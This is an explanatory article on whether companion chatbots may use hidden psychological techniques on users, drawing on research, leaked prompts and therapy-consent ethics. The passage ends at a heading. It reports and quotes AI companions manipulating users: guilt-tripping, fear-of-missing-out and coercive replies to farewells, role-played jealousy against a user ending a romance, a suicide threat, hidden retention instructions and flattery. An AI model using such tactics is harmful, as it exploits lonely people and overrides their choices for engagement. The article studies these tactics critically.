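# Is It Acceptable for a Companion AI to Use Undisclosed Psychological Techniques on Its Users?

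## What counts as an undisclosed psychological technique in a companion AI?

A companion AI is a chatbot that people use for a continuing social, emotional or romantic relationship, whether or not its maker designed it for that purpose. Its operator, the company that offers it to the public, decides much of how it talks and can direct it to apply methods from psychotherapy, persuasion research or marketing without telling the user. A psychological technique here is a method that someone chooses because they expect it to change how a person feels, thinks or acts. It is undisclosed when nobody has told the person about its use, its aim or its beneficiary, and the person could not easily find out.

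In an invented case, Marta has moved to a new city and is on a free trial of a companion app, where she talks to a character named Robin. Late on a Sunday, she writes that she hasn't spoken to anyone since Friday and is thinking of going to bed. Robin answers: "That sounds like a long, quiet weekend. Last week you said the woman next to you at pottery made you laugh. What was it she said?" Marta sees that message, Robin's picture and a label in small grey type identifying Robin as an AI. She writes for another twenty minutes and goes to bed in a better mood.

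She does not see the instructions that the operator has placed before the conversation. The model must name the user's feeling before anything else when she seems low, remind her of a recent time she got on well with someone so that she feels more able to try again, end on a question that invites a long answer, and never mention these instructions. The operator's software has added a note that rates her as probably lonely and records that her trial ends on Tuesday. The model must also keep users in the last week of a trial talking for at least fifteen minutes, because longer sessions are associated with more subscriptions. Most of these instructions would fit in a handbook for volunteer counsellors, but the one about the trial would not.

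### Companion AIs and their users

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companions as chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, often by taking on an intimate social role. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) lists friend, mentor, family member and romantic partner among these roles, and *Frictionless Love* (2026) adds caregivers and substitutes for therapists. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, 2025) distinguishes general assistants such as ChatGPT from companion apps such as Replika, where the user talks to one central chatbot and customises it over time, and from character platforms such as Character.AI, where users create many chatbots and publish them for others.

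Defining companion AI by design alone would miss many of the relationships people form with chatbots. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) points out that people form companionships, some of them romantic, with general chatbots not expressly designed for it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same underlying software, so companions are distinguished by their relational purpose and the configuration that serves it. People also don't always classify their own use reliably. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" when describing the relationship in their own words.

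The number of people involved depends heavily on what counts as companion use. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University ran in May, puts the figure at 27% of American adults who use the internet. This count is generous because it includes anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven personal purposes, including amusement, which 66% of the group reported. About 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. About 31% called their chatbot a friend, or roughly one in twelve adult internet users. Most of them were using general assistants; 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI.

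The numbers look higher among younger people, though the questions differ. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* for 404 Media, reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness leads people to the chatbot, whether the chatbot affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. The Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* covers a younger group, nearly 2,850 people aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France. According to the lab's summary, *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots*, roughly a third of the American and Brazilian teenagers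 frequently used chatbots to role-play, express their thoughts and feelings or socialise. Even among young adults, only a minority seems to use AI for romance. The Wheatley Institute's *Secret Soulmates* found that 10% to 15% of young adults with a human partner interact regularly with an AI romantic companion, and that another 20% to 30% have at least tried one.

Marta is not quite the typical user. In a survey of 404 regular companion users that Bengio and colleagues reproduce, enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing, ahead of wanting company. But some companion apps have tens of millions of active users, so even a small lonely minority is many people.

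### How a technique gets into the conversation

The most direct way to give a companion AI a psychological technique is through the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the software places before each conversation, usually hidden from the user. A language model replies by continuing the text it receives, so an instruction to name the user's feeling changes the reply without any change to the model. An operator can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, give different versions to different groups of users, or have the software insert facts about an individual, like the note on Marta's trial. Sometimes a user writes the instructions instead. On Character.AI, as Zhang and colleagues describe, a user can build a bot by specifying its name, personality and behavioural guidelines, and other people can then talk to it. The bot may use a technique on them that the operator never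 wrote and perhaps never saw.

A developer can also instill a technique through training, which takes longer than writing an instruction and leaves no written instruction to point to. Once a model can produce fluent text, developers commonly have it generate several replies to the same message, score them, and adjust the model's internal parameters so that replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The scores can come from paid raters, users' approval, another model or, in principle, a business measure such as whether the user came back the next day. Suppose Robin's developer had rewarded long sessions and written no instruction about them. The model might well learn to end its messages with a question, or to bring up something personal just as the user says goodnight, because such replies scored better. The developer would have chosen the reward without choosing the technique,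 and might be unable to say which techniques the reward had produced. Zhang and colleagues attribute chatbots' sycophancy, their tendency to flatter and agree, partly to design that aims at engagement. In the Elon survey, 35% of users said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

Other patterns come from imitation, and nobody may have chosen them. Language models first learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, including advice columns, romance novels, self-help books and sales copy. A model that replies to a lonely user the way people usually would will console and reassure, and occasionally try to make the user feel guilty.

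In Scholich's study, chatbots used therapeutic language without being told to act as therapists. The researchers gave two scripted scenarios, one about a relationship and one about depression and social anxiety, to 17 licensed therapists and to chatbots that included ChatGPT, Replika and Pi. They then coded each reply against a standard list of therapeutic interventions. On average, the chatbots affirmed the user 2.3 times, against 0.8 for the therapists, and reassured the user 1.6 times, against 0.2. They asked for more detail about half as often as the therapists did. These results are consistent with imitation but don't establish it as the cause, since each product also had its own training and presumably its own system prompt. The chatbots date from May 2024, several generations ago, and current ones may behave differently.

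A habit that a model picks up by imitation is hard to classify as a technique, because a technique is a method someone chooses for its effect. It seems reasonable to decide based on what the operator knows. A habit of reassurance that no one has noticed is just a property of the model. Although Marta would notice no difference, the habit becomes a technique if the operator learns that it keeps people talking and leaves it in for that reason, much as if an employee had typed it into the system prompt.

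### Five things an operator can hide

An operator can conceal that the speaker is an AI, what method it uses, what the method is for, what the system has inferred about the user's state of mind, and who benefits. The operator can reveal any one of these while concealing the rest.

Marta knows from the grey line under the picture that Robin is an AI. She can also read every word of Robin's message, but she can't see the method behind it. The question about the pottery class looks to her like something Robin happened to remember. She can't tell that the message follows a recipe of a named feeling, then a past success, then an open question, or that other users got the same recipe that evening.

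The recipe is meant to make Marta feel more able to approach people and to keep her in the app for fifteen minutes. She hasn't heard of either aim, so she hasn't had a chance to decide what she thinks of them. She might welcome the first and resent the second, or be indifferent to both.

The system's inferences about her are easier to overlook, because she supplied the information behind them. She wrote that she had not spoken to anyone since Friday, and the system inferred that she was lonely and adjusted Robin's manner to suit. She never said she was lonely, and she does not know that the system made this inference or acted on it. If it is wrong, perhaps because she enjoys quiet weekends, she cannot correct it.

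Both she and the operator benefit from the question about the pottery class, which may cheer her up and may also help to sell a subscription. Who benefits is probably the hardest of the five for a user to work out from the conversation alone, because a message written for her sake can be word for word the same as one written for revenue.

So Marta knows that she is talking to an AI but knows none of the other four things, and knowing this may even mislead her about the rest. A respondent in the Elon survey praised AI because it "doesn't have an ego" and has nothing to prove, a natural thought about a machine, but one that overlooks the company behind it. Another said that AI does not care about people but is good at making them feel that it does, and added, "That's what it is paid to do." In the same survey, 27% said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking. Suspicions like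 these fall short of disclosure because the user still cannot tell whether the behaviour comes from an instruction, a reward in training, or nothing that anyone intended.

Disclosure can also be accurate but partial. Robin's operator might state on a help page that Robin uses reflective listening to support users' wellbeing. That would reveal the method and one of its aims but leave out the loneliness rating, the fifteen minutes and the subscription.

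Some influence is not hidden in any of these ways. Anyone can hear that Robin's tone is warm. In the Elon survey, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them. If Marta had asked Robin to remind her of times when she got on well with people, the reminder in the same message would have been a technique she knew about and had requested. Fine print is a harder case. An operator who describes everything in the fourteenth clause of the terms of service has in some sense told the user, but has hardly made it easy for her to find out. How easy it has to be is a matter of degree.

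### Consent, autonomy, paternalism and manipulation

Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a capable person who has received and understood the relevant information. Writers on bioethics often break it into five elements, which the reference article *Informed Consent* lists as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how the doctrine became dominant in medicine during the twentieth century, replacing an ethos in which the doctor knew best. Marta is a competent adult, nobody forced her to install the app, and she tapped a button marked "agree". But the method was not disclosed to her, so she could not understand what she was agreeing to.

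Autonomy is a person's capacity to direct their own life by reasons they recognise as their own. Bengio and colleagues describe it as self-rule and divide it into authenticity and agency. In their account, authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and do not result from manipulation or deception. Agency is the freedom and ability to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, in which they include understanding, planning and self-regulation.

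Paternalism is interference with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. The instruction to build up Marta's confidence could be paternalistic, if steering her mood and plans without telling her counts as interference. The instruction about the trial is not paternalistic, because it was not for her good.

Persuasion here means openly offering someone reasons that they can weigh and reject. Robin would have been persuading Marta if it had told her that she should go back to the pottery class because she had enjoyed herself there. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes, but they have not settled whether all influence between those two counts as manipulation. *Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes it as a way of getting a person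 to do something they were not initially inclined to do, and treats it as a form of power. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) finds that the field still lacks a broad theory of what manipulation means and of its moral status. Robin's question about the woman at pottery falls somewhere in the unsettled middle between persuasion and coercion, because Marta stayed up although the question gave her no reason to.

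## Which hidden techniques have companion AIs been found to use?

Robin's instructions are invented, so a reader can see all of them. Outsiders rarely see all of a real companion AI's instructions. They mostly record what the chatbot writes and infer the instructions from that, though users have occasionally obtained an actual prompt and companies have published some of theirs. The most thorough recordings cover what chatbots write when a user says goodbye.

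### Keeping people from leaving

Julian De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and his colleagues Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan Uğuralp first checked how people leave companion apps. Between 11% and 20% of users, depending on the data set, said an explicit goodbye, and on some apps more than half did so after a long conversation. De Freitas pointed out in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that these users have volunteered that they are about to leave, and a company that earns money from engagement may be tempted to use the moment.

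The team then tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish, which focuses on mental health. They used a language model to simulate the user. After four exchanges, it sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the chatbot's reply. They did this 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time, and two people independently coded the 1,200 replies.

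The researchers counted an answer as manipulative if it used at least one of six tactics. The table gives an example of each tactic, its share of the manipulative answers, and the average number of messages people sent after saying goodbye in a later experiment. That average was 0.23 after a neutral farewell.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative answers | Messages after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
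| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% | 3.60 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% | 1.59 |
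| Ignoring the goodbye | Marta types that she is off to bed, and Robin asks what she is cooking tomorrow (invented) | 3% | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers combined tactics.

The rate of manipulative answers was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and 0% for Flourish. The average usually quoted from the later version of the study is 37%, and the HBS AI Institute's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) gives "over one-third", but another version of the study gives 43%. The averages plausibly differ because they cover different apps. The 37% leaves out Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%. Leaving out both Flourish and Chai gives 43%.

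De Freitas and colleagues ran preregistered experiments to test whether the tactics work, fixing their analysis plan before collecting the data. In one, 1,161 American adults each talked for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4 to resemble a companion app. A pop-up then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

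All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer, and appealing to the fear of missing out had the strongest effect. When Jessie wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", people sent an average of 3.6 messages afterward and stayed for 98 seconds. Those who got a plain goodbye sent about 0.2 messages and stayed for 16 seconds. The difference of about 3.4 messages is more than 14 times the baseline, which is presumably where the much-quoted 14-fold increase comes from. The multiple is large mainly because the baseline is small. The tactic kept people about 80 seconds longer, which is not much for one person but might be useful to a company with millions of users.

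People did not seem to stay because they enjoyed it. The researchers asked them how curious, angry, guilty and entertained Jessie's reply had made them feel, and tested statistically which feelings could account for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for much of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger went with extra messages under every tactic but not with extra time, probably because people wrote back briefly to object. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, enjoyment was about 57 points out of 100 whether or not Jessie used the tactic, while curiosity rose from about 51 to 68. Whether people had talked to Jessie for five minutes or fifteen also made no difference.

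The evidence that enjoyment did not rise is stronger than the evidence that curiosity kept people talking. The evidence for curiosity comes from people's ratings of their own feelings afterward, and those who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment. Politeness may also have mattered. When the researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, they found that 75% of people had repeated that they were leaving and 43% had replied courteously. One person answered Jessie's pleas with "You have been more than enough." These were paid participants who said goodbye because a pop-up prompted them to, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year might well react differently. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that guilt matters more in longer relationships.

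In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one goodbye and the app's reply, then said whether they would quit the app, warn others or hold the company liable. The needy and coercive replies did badly on every measure. The fear-of-missing-out reply did no worse than a neutral one on any of them, although it had been the most effective at keeping people in the chat. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. But readers did find the message more manipulative than the neutral one, which suggests that they at least partly noticed the tactic but didn't hold it against the company. According to the HBS AI Institute, curiosity kept fewer people talking when they perceived an intention to manipulate them.

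### Did anyone design the farewells?

The audit is good evidence of what the apps did in 2025, but it doesn't establish that anyone designed them to do it. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or a side effect of either. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters. A character that a Character.AI user wrote as a possessive vampire may describe grabbing the user's arm even if the company did nothing to encourage it. A model could also have learned to say "You're leaving already?" from human writing, where hosts often say it to departing guests.

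Flourish is evidence that a companion app can do without these farewells. The operators of the other apps have had more than a year to read the study. Any farewells they have kept for the extra engagement now count as techniques, however they originated, as Robin's habit of reassurance would.

The same uncertainty applies to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, for which Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Most participants also shared excerpts from their chats. When one man told his companion he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. One woman's companion repeatedly asked whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another woman tried to break up with a jealous character, who said he would kill himself if she left. The threat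 frightened her enough that she is now wary of trying again.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these systems to hold on to users. Their evidence is stronger for some features than for others. The man tired of studying was using ChatGPT, a general assistant, and the character who threatened suicide was created by another user, who modelled him on a mentally ill man in a novel. Phone notifications are stronger evidence of company design. One woman was visiting her boyfriend when her companion sent messages to her phone asking why she was with a person and not with him. A language model may have written the messages, but it can't send notifications unless someone has built that feature.

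Fixed text is clearer evidence of a deliberate technique than text a model generates. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a study of users' stories, describes an app whose account-deletion notice invoked "the love that we shared", which the user who reported it called "weirdly manipulative". Somebody presumably wrote and approved that sentence for everyone who tries to delete an account. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, alleging that Replika "love bombs" new users, overwhelming them with declarations of love and need. The allegation is unproven, and the same paper notes that a model could learn such habits from the plentiful jealous talk in online forums and fiction.

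### Ani and the jealous girlfriend

In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to its chatbot Grok. The best known is Ani, a 22-year-old anime woman. On launch day, the X account Tech Dev Notes posted what it claimed were her instructions. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* quotes them as making her the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a codependent relationship, one who expects "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Codependence usually means an unhealthy relationship in which one partner depends on being needed by the other. Tech Dev Notes' own profile of the character, *Ani*, adds that she can be "extremely jealous and possessive".

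A stranger's post would be weak evidence on its own, but other reports are consistent with it. MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns*, published the week of the launch, also attributes the word "codependent" to xAI's instructions. A month later, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for its characters, including Ani. The OECD's incident entry, *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), lists coverage from 18 August. Another of the exposed prompts, for a conspiracy theorist, included the line "Keep the human engaged by asking follow up questions when appropriate." This is close to Robin's instruction to end on an open question, but it also states the aim of keeping the user engaged.

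Part of the design was visible to users and resembled a video game. Euronews (2025) described an "affection system" in which the user's choices affect whether Ani blushes or sends a heart. Conger's *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* cites online guides saying that users earn points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams, and that higher levels unlock more explicit content. But users could not see, at least until the prompts came out, that xAI had specified the jealousy in advance.

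Some people want a fictional girlfriend to get jealous, so her jealousy need not be a trick. In *'My Dataset of Love'* (2025), a study of people with AI partners, a woman said she loved knowing her companion got jealous because it added "a flirtatious tension". She might have been a little disappointed to read an instruction telling it to act jealous, but she would hardly have felt deceived.

Carlos, a Grok user who spoke to Conger, told Ani that he was married and no longer wanted their conversations to be intimate. "She just went berserk on me," he said. The chatbot swore at him and expressed jealousy, and when he reminded it that it was an AI and that this was real life, it reacted as if insulted. He later deleted his chat history. His account fits the exposed prompt well, but it is one man's recollection, and the model might have behaved this way without being told to. xAI did not respond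 to Conger's questions about the chatbots and their safeguards.

Carlos was trying to end the romance, and the character's role-played jealousy worked against that decision. It is hard to say whether xAI intended this. A character instructed to demand undivided adoration will tend to resist being left, so an instruction written for the story can also work as a retention technique.

xAI has defended openness about its instructions in general. Igor Babuschkin, then at the company, wrote in a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that xAI did not protect its system prompts because users should be able to see what it asks Grok to do. Willison found a gap between this principle and the company's practice. When xAI explained why Grok had produced antisemitic remarks in July 2025, it blamed a line of the system prompt that was missing from the prompts it had published.

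### Claude's instructions about mental health

Anthropic does not sell its assistant Claude as a companion, but some people use it as one. A woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had been in a relationship with Claude and Google's assistant Gemini for more than a year.

In 2025, users noticed extra text appearing in long conversations with Claude. They could read it in the thinking log, which shows the model's working. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes passages instructing Claude to stop opening its replies with praise, examine users' theories critically, and give honest feedback even when it was unwelcome. If Claude noticed signs of "mania, psychosis, dissociation, or loss of attachment with reality", it was to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved. A user who had been chatting happily for hours could therefore find Claude cooler and more sceptical, and would not know why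 without opening the log.

The instruction was partly public. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude app, and the 2025 prompt contained much the same passage about mania and psychosis, along with an instruction to share such concerns openly with the user. If Claude follows that instruction, the user hears the suspicion and can dispute it, whereas the note on Marta's loneliness came with an order never to mention it.

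Fitzgerald, who uses Claude and writes about design, objects less to the monitoring than to seeing it happen. He compares the user to a restaurant customer who overhears the manager telling the waiter to stop being friendly, and he wants safety measures to run invisibly. But a customer who doesn't overhear the manager still gets a colder waiter and has no way of finding out why. Fitzgerald also asks for clear explanations, consent and the option to switch such features off, and it is hard to see how a company could offer these for something it keeps invisible. His only evidence of harm is users' complaints, some of them angry.

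Anthropic evidently meant to protect users. It describes sycophancy as especially concerning when a user may be losing touch with reality, because a model that agrees with everything can feed a delusion. In a test on older models' real conversations, some of which may already have become sycophantic, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic attributes the difference to training Haiku to push back more, which sometimes felt excessive to users, and reducing that tendency in Opus. A company therefore partly chooses how often its assistant contradicts a lonely or confused person. Anthropic disclosed its choice in a blog post, but users would not see it from within a conversation.

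The company handles the risk of suicide more visibly. A separate small model scans conversations on the Claude app for signs of suicidal thoughts, and when it finds them, the app shows a banner directing the user to helplines and other human support. The user may not have known about the scanning, but the banner immediately shows roughly what the scan flagged.

### Go to sleep

An AI can also send caring messages without any policy behind them. In May 2026, *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that hundreds of people on Reddit had described Claude urging them to rest, sometimes repeatedly. Claude told one of them, "Now go to sleep again. Again. For the THIRD time tonight…" Some users found this thoughtful, while others were irritated, partly because Claude often got the time wrong and told people to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning.

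Users suspected that Anthropic had a hidden policy, either to look after their wellbeing or to save computing power by getting them to leave. Quiroz-Gutierrez considered both unlikely. Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, wrote on X that the behaviour was a "character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. One outside expert guessed that Claude was repeating phrases common in its training data. Another suggested a hidden system prompt or a habit of wrapping up when a conversation nears the maximum length the model can process.

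McAllister's remark is the best evidence available, but it is a short post by one employee, and Anthropic had not answered the reporter's questions when the article appeared. If he is right, the reminders did not start as a technique, and the stated plan to remove them is some evidence that they did not become one. The users' suspicions were still reasonable, because "get some rest" would have looked the same to them under either explanation.

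### What was hidden, and who brought it to light

The cases look rather different when sorted by what the user could not see.

| Case | Apparent aim | What the user could not see | Who supplied the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farewell tactics | Retention, if anyone intended them | Whether there was a method or an aim, and who benefited | Researchers |
| Pleas for care, jealousy and threats | Unclear; retention in effect | Whether the company, another user or imitation was behind them | Users' accounts and chat logs, gathered by researchers |
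| Deletion notice | Retention | The wording was visible; the company's motive was unstated | A user, quoted by researchers |
| Ani | Role-play, with retention mixed in | The instruction to be jealous and codependent | Users and journalists; xAI did not answer Conger's questions |
| Long-conversation reminder | Protection | The trigger and the watch for symptoms, unless the user opened the log | Users; Anthropic published related instructions |
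| Sleep reminders | None, according to a member of staff | Where the habit came from | Users; one Anthropic employee |

Almost all the evidence about techniques for retaining users comes from outsiders, while much of the evidence about techniques for protecting them comes from a company. This difference probably reflects what companies choose to publicize more than how common each aim is. A company benefits from publishing an instruction to watch for psychosis but would gain nothing by publishing one to hold on to users whose trials are about to end. The lack of published instructions like Robin's is therefore weak evidence that they don't exist.

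None of these products concealed that the user was talking to an AI, although some of the chatbots made this less clear in conversation. One woman's companion told her that he "truly existed". Another woman, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photograph of the place, and he recommended a restaurant where he said he had eaten with colleagues. She later found the restaurant. She knew he had made up the meal but felt less lonely anyway. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to a chatbot, although most of the recent American bills on chatbot safety focus on reminding them.

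## What must a therapist tell a client about the method?

Psychotherapists also choose their words for effect, often in ways that a client can't detect. When a therapist repeats the end of a client's sentence as a question, for example, the client may not know whether the therapist is curious or following a manual. Therapists have argued since at least the 1980s about how much of this to explain to clients beforehand.

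### How consent reached psychotherapy

Informed consent came late to psychotherapy. As Beahrs and Gutheil (2001) recount in *Informed Consent in Psychotherapy*, the requirement took hold first for surgery, then for other medical procedures and then for medication, while therapists largely escaped it. Therapy sessions were confidential, so outsiders rarely learned what happened in them. Therapy involved no incisions, and patients were awake and could presumably judge how it was going. A patient who got worse would have had great trouble proving that therapy was the cause.

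*Osheroff v. Chestnut Lodge* drew attention to the gap in the 1980s. Osheroff had spent a year as an inpatient at a prestigious institution, where intensive psychoanalytic treatment for major depression had not helped him. He left, took antidepressants prescribed elsewhere, and by his own account responded well. He argued that he would have avoided a year of misery and saved a great deal of money if someone had told him about medication at the start. The parties settled, so the case set no formal precedent, but it started a public argument among psychiatrists. Gerald Klerman wanted to apply the standards of informed consent rigorously to psychotherapy, while Alan Stone thought doing so would be highly problematic.

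A second wave of lawsuits began in the late 1980s, when some clients sued people for abuse they had come to remember during therapy. Within about five years, people were suing the therapists instead, and from 1994 courts held therapists liable for the harm done to the people accused. As in the first wave, nearly every complaint alleged that the therapist had failed to mention other approaches.

Osheroff's complaint was that nobody had offered him an alternative, and it had little to do with how psychoanalysis works. In the memory cases, the method itself mattered more. Memory is vulnerable to suggestion, and a client who did not know this had no reason to doubt what she seemed to recall. This was the fact she most needed, and she could have lacked it even if she knew her therapy's name, price and length.

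Beahrs and Gutheil recommend that a therapist disclose whatever is material to the particular patient's decision. The therapist should disclose more when the treatment is costly, risky or controversial, or when there are good alternatives. For example, someone who asks for psychoanalysis, which takes a great deal of time and money, should hear that there is good evidence for cheaper treatments. A therapist can't justify silence by pointing out that colleagues are silent too, because the American ruling in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) established that professional custom does not excuse violating a patient's autonomy.

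They also think that consent protects clients from some therapists who, they write, speak unabashedly of "hooking" a patient into a system of treatment whose theory can explain whatever happens next. A client who has heard about rival methods and the evidence against this one is harder to hook. Information about money can also be withheld. Many American managed-care companies had forbidden practitioners to tell patients about the financial limits on their treatment, much as Robin was ordered never to mention its instructions. In response, the psychiatrists' code required disclosure of financial incentives that limit appropriate care.

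### What the psychologists' code requires

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA) binds APA members, and many state licensing boards also apply it. The litigation partly shaped the code's standard on consent to therapy, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy. The standard requires psychologists to tell clients, as early as feasible, about the nature and anticipated course of therapy, the fees, the involvement of third parties and the limits of confidentiality. Psychologists must also give clients enough opportunity to ask questions.

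Only the word "nature" concerns the method. A psychologist could plausibly satisfy the requirement by saying "this is cognitive behavioural therapy, and we'll meet weekly until about Easter". The code explicitly requires a discussion of risks and alternatives only when a treatment has no generally recognised techniques. Psychoanalysis has had recognised techniques for a century, so the standard would not clearly have required a psychologist to tell Osheroff about antidepressants. The psychiatrists' code is stricter, since it directs them to mention options they do not provide.

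The table compares the current wording of the APA's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* with the December 2024 draft revision (APA, 2024).

| Subject | In force | December 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| What therapy clients hear | Nature and course of therapy, fees, third parties, limits of confidentiality | The same, plus any disclosures that the law requires |
| Aims of the service | Named explicitly for work with or through organisations | Named for individual clients too |
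| Methods without recognised techniques | Developing nature, risks, alternatives, voluntary participation | The same, but without alternatives |
| Later changes | Updates on particular matters, such as confidentiality | Consent is "continuous"; psychologists update the information when circumstances change |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Disclosure when it contributed substantively or affected professional judgment |

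The draft would ask therapists to tell clients more about aims and less about alternatives, and would add nothing about how a method works. As far as public documents show, it is not yet binding. The Ethics Code Task Force (2025), which is writing the draft, received more than 2,650 comments and announced that it would publish a revised version for further comment. APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, the programme for the association's August 2026 convention, still referred to a "current draft". Counsellors have a separate code, and its final revision was due in autumn 2026, according to the American Counseling Association's *ACA Code of Ethics* page.

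### How much is enough?

Most writers on the subject would ask therapists to disclose more than the APA's minimum. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, whose list is typical, wants every client to be told about the reasonable alternatives, including no treatment, and their relative risks and benefits, as well as the therapist's credentials and the client's right to stop without penalty. On this view, a client needs to know which treatment she is getting, what could go wrong and what else she could try, but she doesn't need a theory of why the treatment works.

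The philosopher Charlotte Blease thinks this leaves out something important. Her example in *Talking more about talking cures* (Blease, 2015) is cognitive behavioural therapy, or CBT. British and American health authorities tell patients, in roughly the same terms, that depression involves distorted thinking and that their mood improves when the therapist helps them notice and correct it. Blease accepts that CBT helps people but denies that this is the main reason it does.

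Her evidence comes from research on common factors, the elements that most psychotherapies share, such as a trusting relationship, empathy and hope. By one estimate, most of the improvement in CBT happens before the therapist introduces the techniques for correcting thoughts. Blease reports that in more than 300 studies, the specific techniques of different therapies accounted for less than 1% of the variation in patients' outcomes. In studies where all the therapists used the same treatment, differences between therapists accounted for about 30% of the variation. Patients who expect a treatment to work also tend to do better, as with a placebo, and therapies with a convincing rationale outperform those that offer none.

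These numbers come from different studies using different methods, so they can't be combined into a single breakdown of what makes therapy work. At least some of the research behind the 1% figure compares one therapy with another, and a small difference between two therapies could mean either that neither set of techniques does much or that both work about equally well. In *Evidence-Based Practice and Psychological Treatments*, Blease, Lilienfeld and Kelley (2016) are more cautious, calling research on the relative weight of these factors controversial while reporting wide agreement that common factors contribute to change. How much the technique matters also depends on the condition. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the best-supported technique is facing the feared situation without performing the ritual, while depression responds to many kinds of therapy.

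Blease proposes that therapists describe CBT to patients without reciting statistics. They would say that the techniques rest on a theory about restructuring thoughts, but that the treatment works best for patients who can readily commit to the theory and the techniques. They should also tell patients that the therapist's empathy and support matter, and that patients are better judges of the relationship than the therapist is.

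A client could act on that last piece of information. Suppose she has had four sessions with a therapist she finds cold. If she believes that CBT works by correcting thoughts, she has reason to treat the coldness as a minor annoyance and get on with the worksheets. But if she knows that the relationship early in therapy predicts the outcome, and that her impression of it is a better guide than the therapist's, she has good reason to look for someone else. Blease worries that patients without this information may blame themselves when therapy fails, and conclude that psychotherapy is not for them when the trouble was one method or one therapist.

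Manuel Trachsel and Jens Gaab reach a similar conclusion from the idea of consent. In *Disclosure of incidental constituents of psychotherapy as a moral obligation* (Trachsel and Gaab, 2016), they argue that if a client is entitled to know which components of a treatment are supposed to produce its effect, she is also entitled to know about expectations and other placebo-like components. They regard these as no less important than the specific techniques. They concede more than Blease does, accepting that disclosure might weaken or even abolish the effect of these components and could worsen the outcome of therapy. They still consider withholding the information paternalistic, and they discuss whether that paternalism could sometimes be justified.

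Blease thinks that nobody has yet shown such a conflict between honesty and the client's good. She points to early trials in which patients improved on placebos they knew were placebos. Whether a technique still works once the client knows about it is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by technique. But even if she is too optimistic about expectations, the argument about the relationship holds, because it is hard to see how learning that trust matters would damage a client's trust in a good therapist.

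### Can information do harm?

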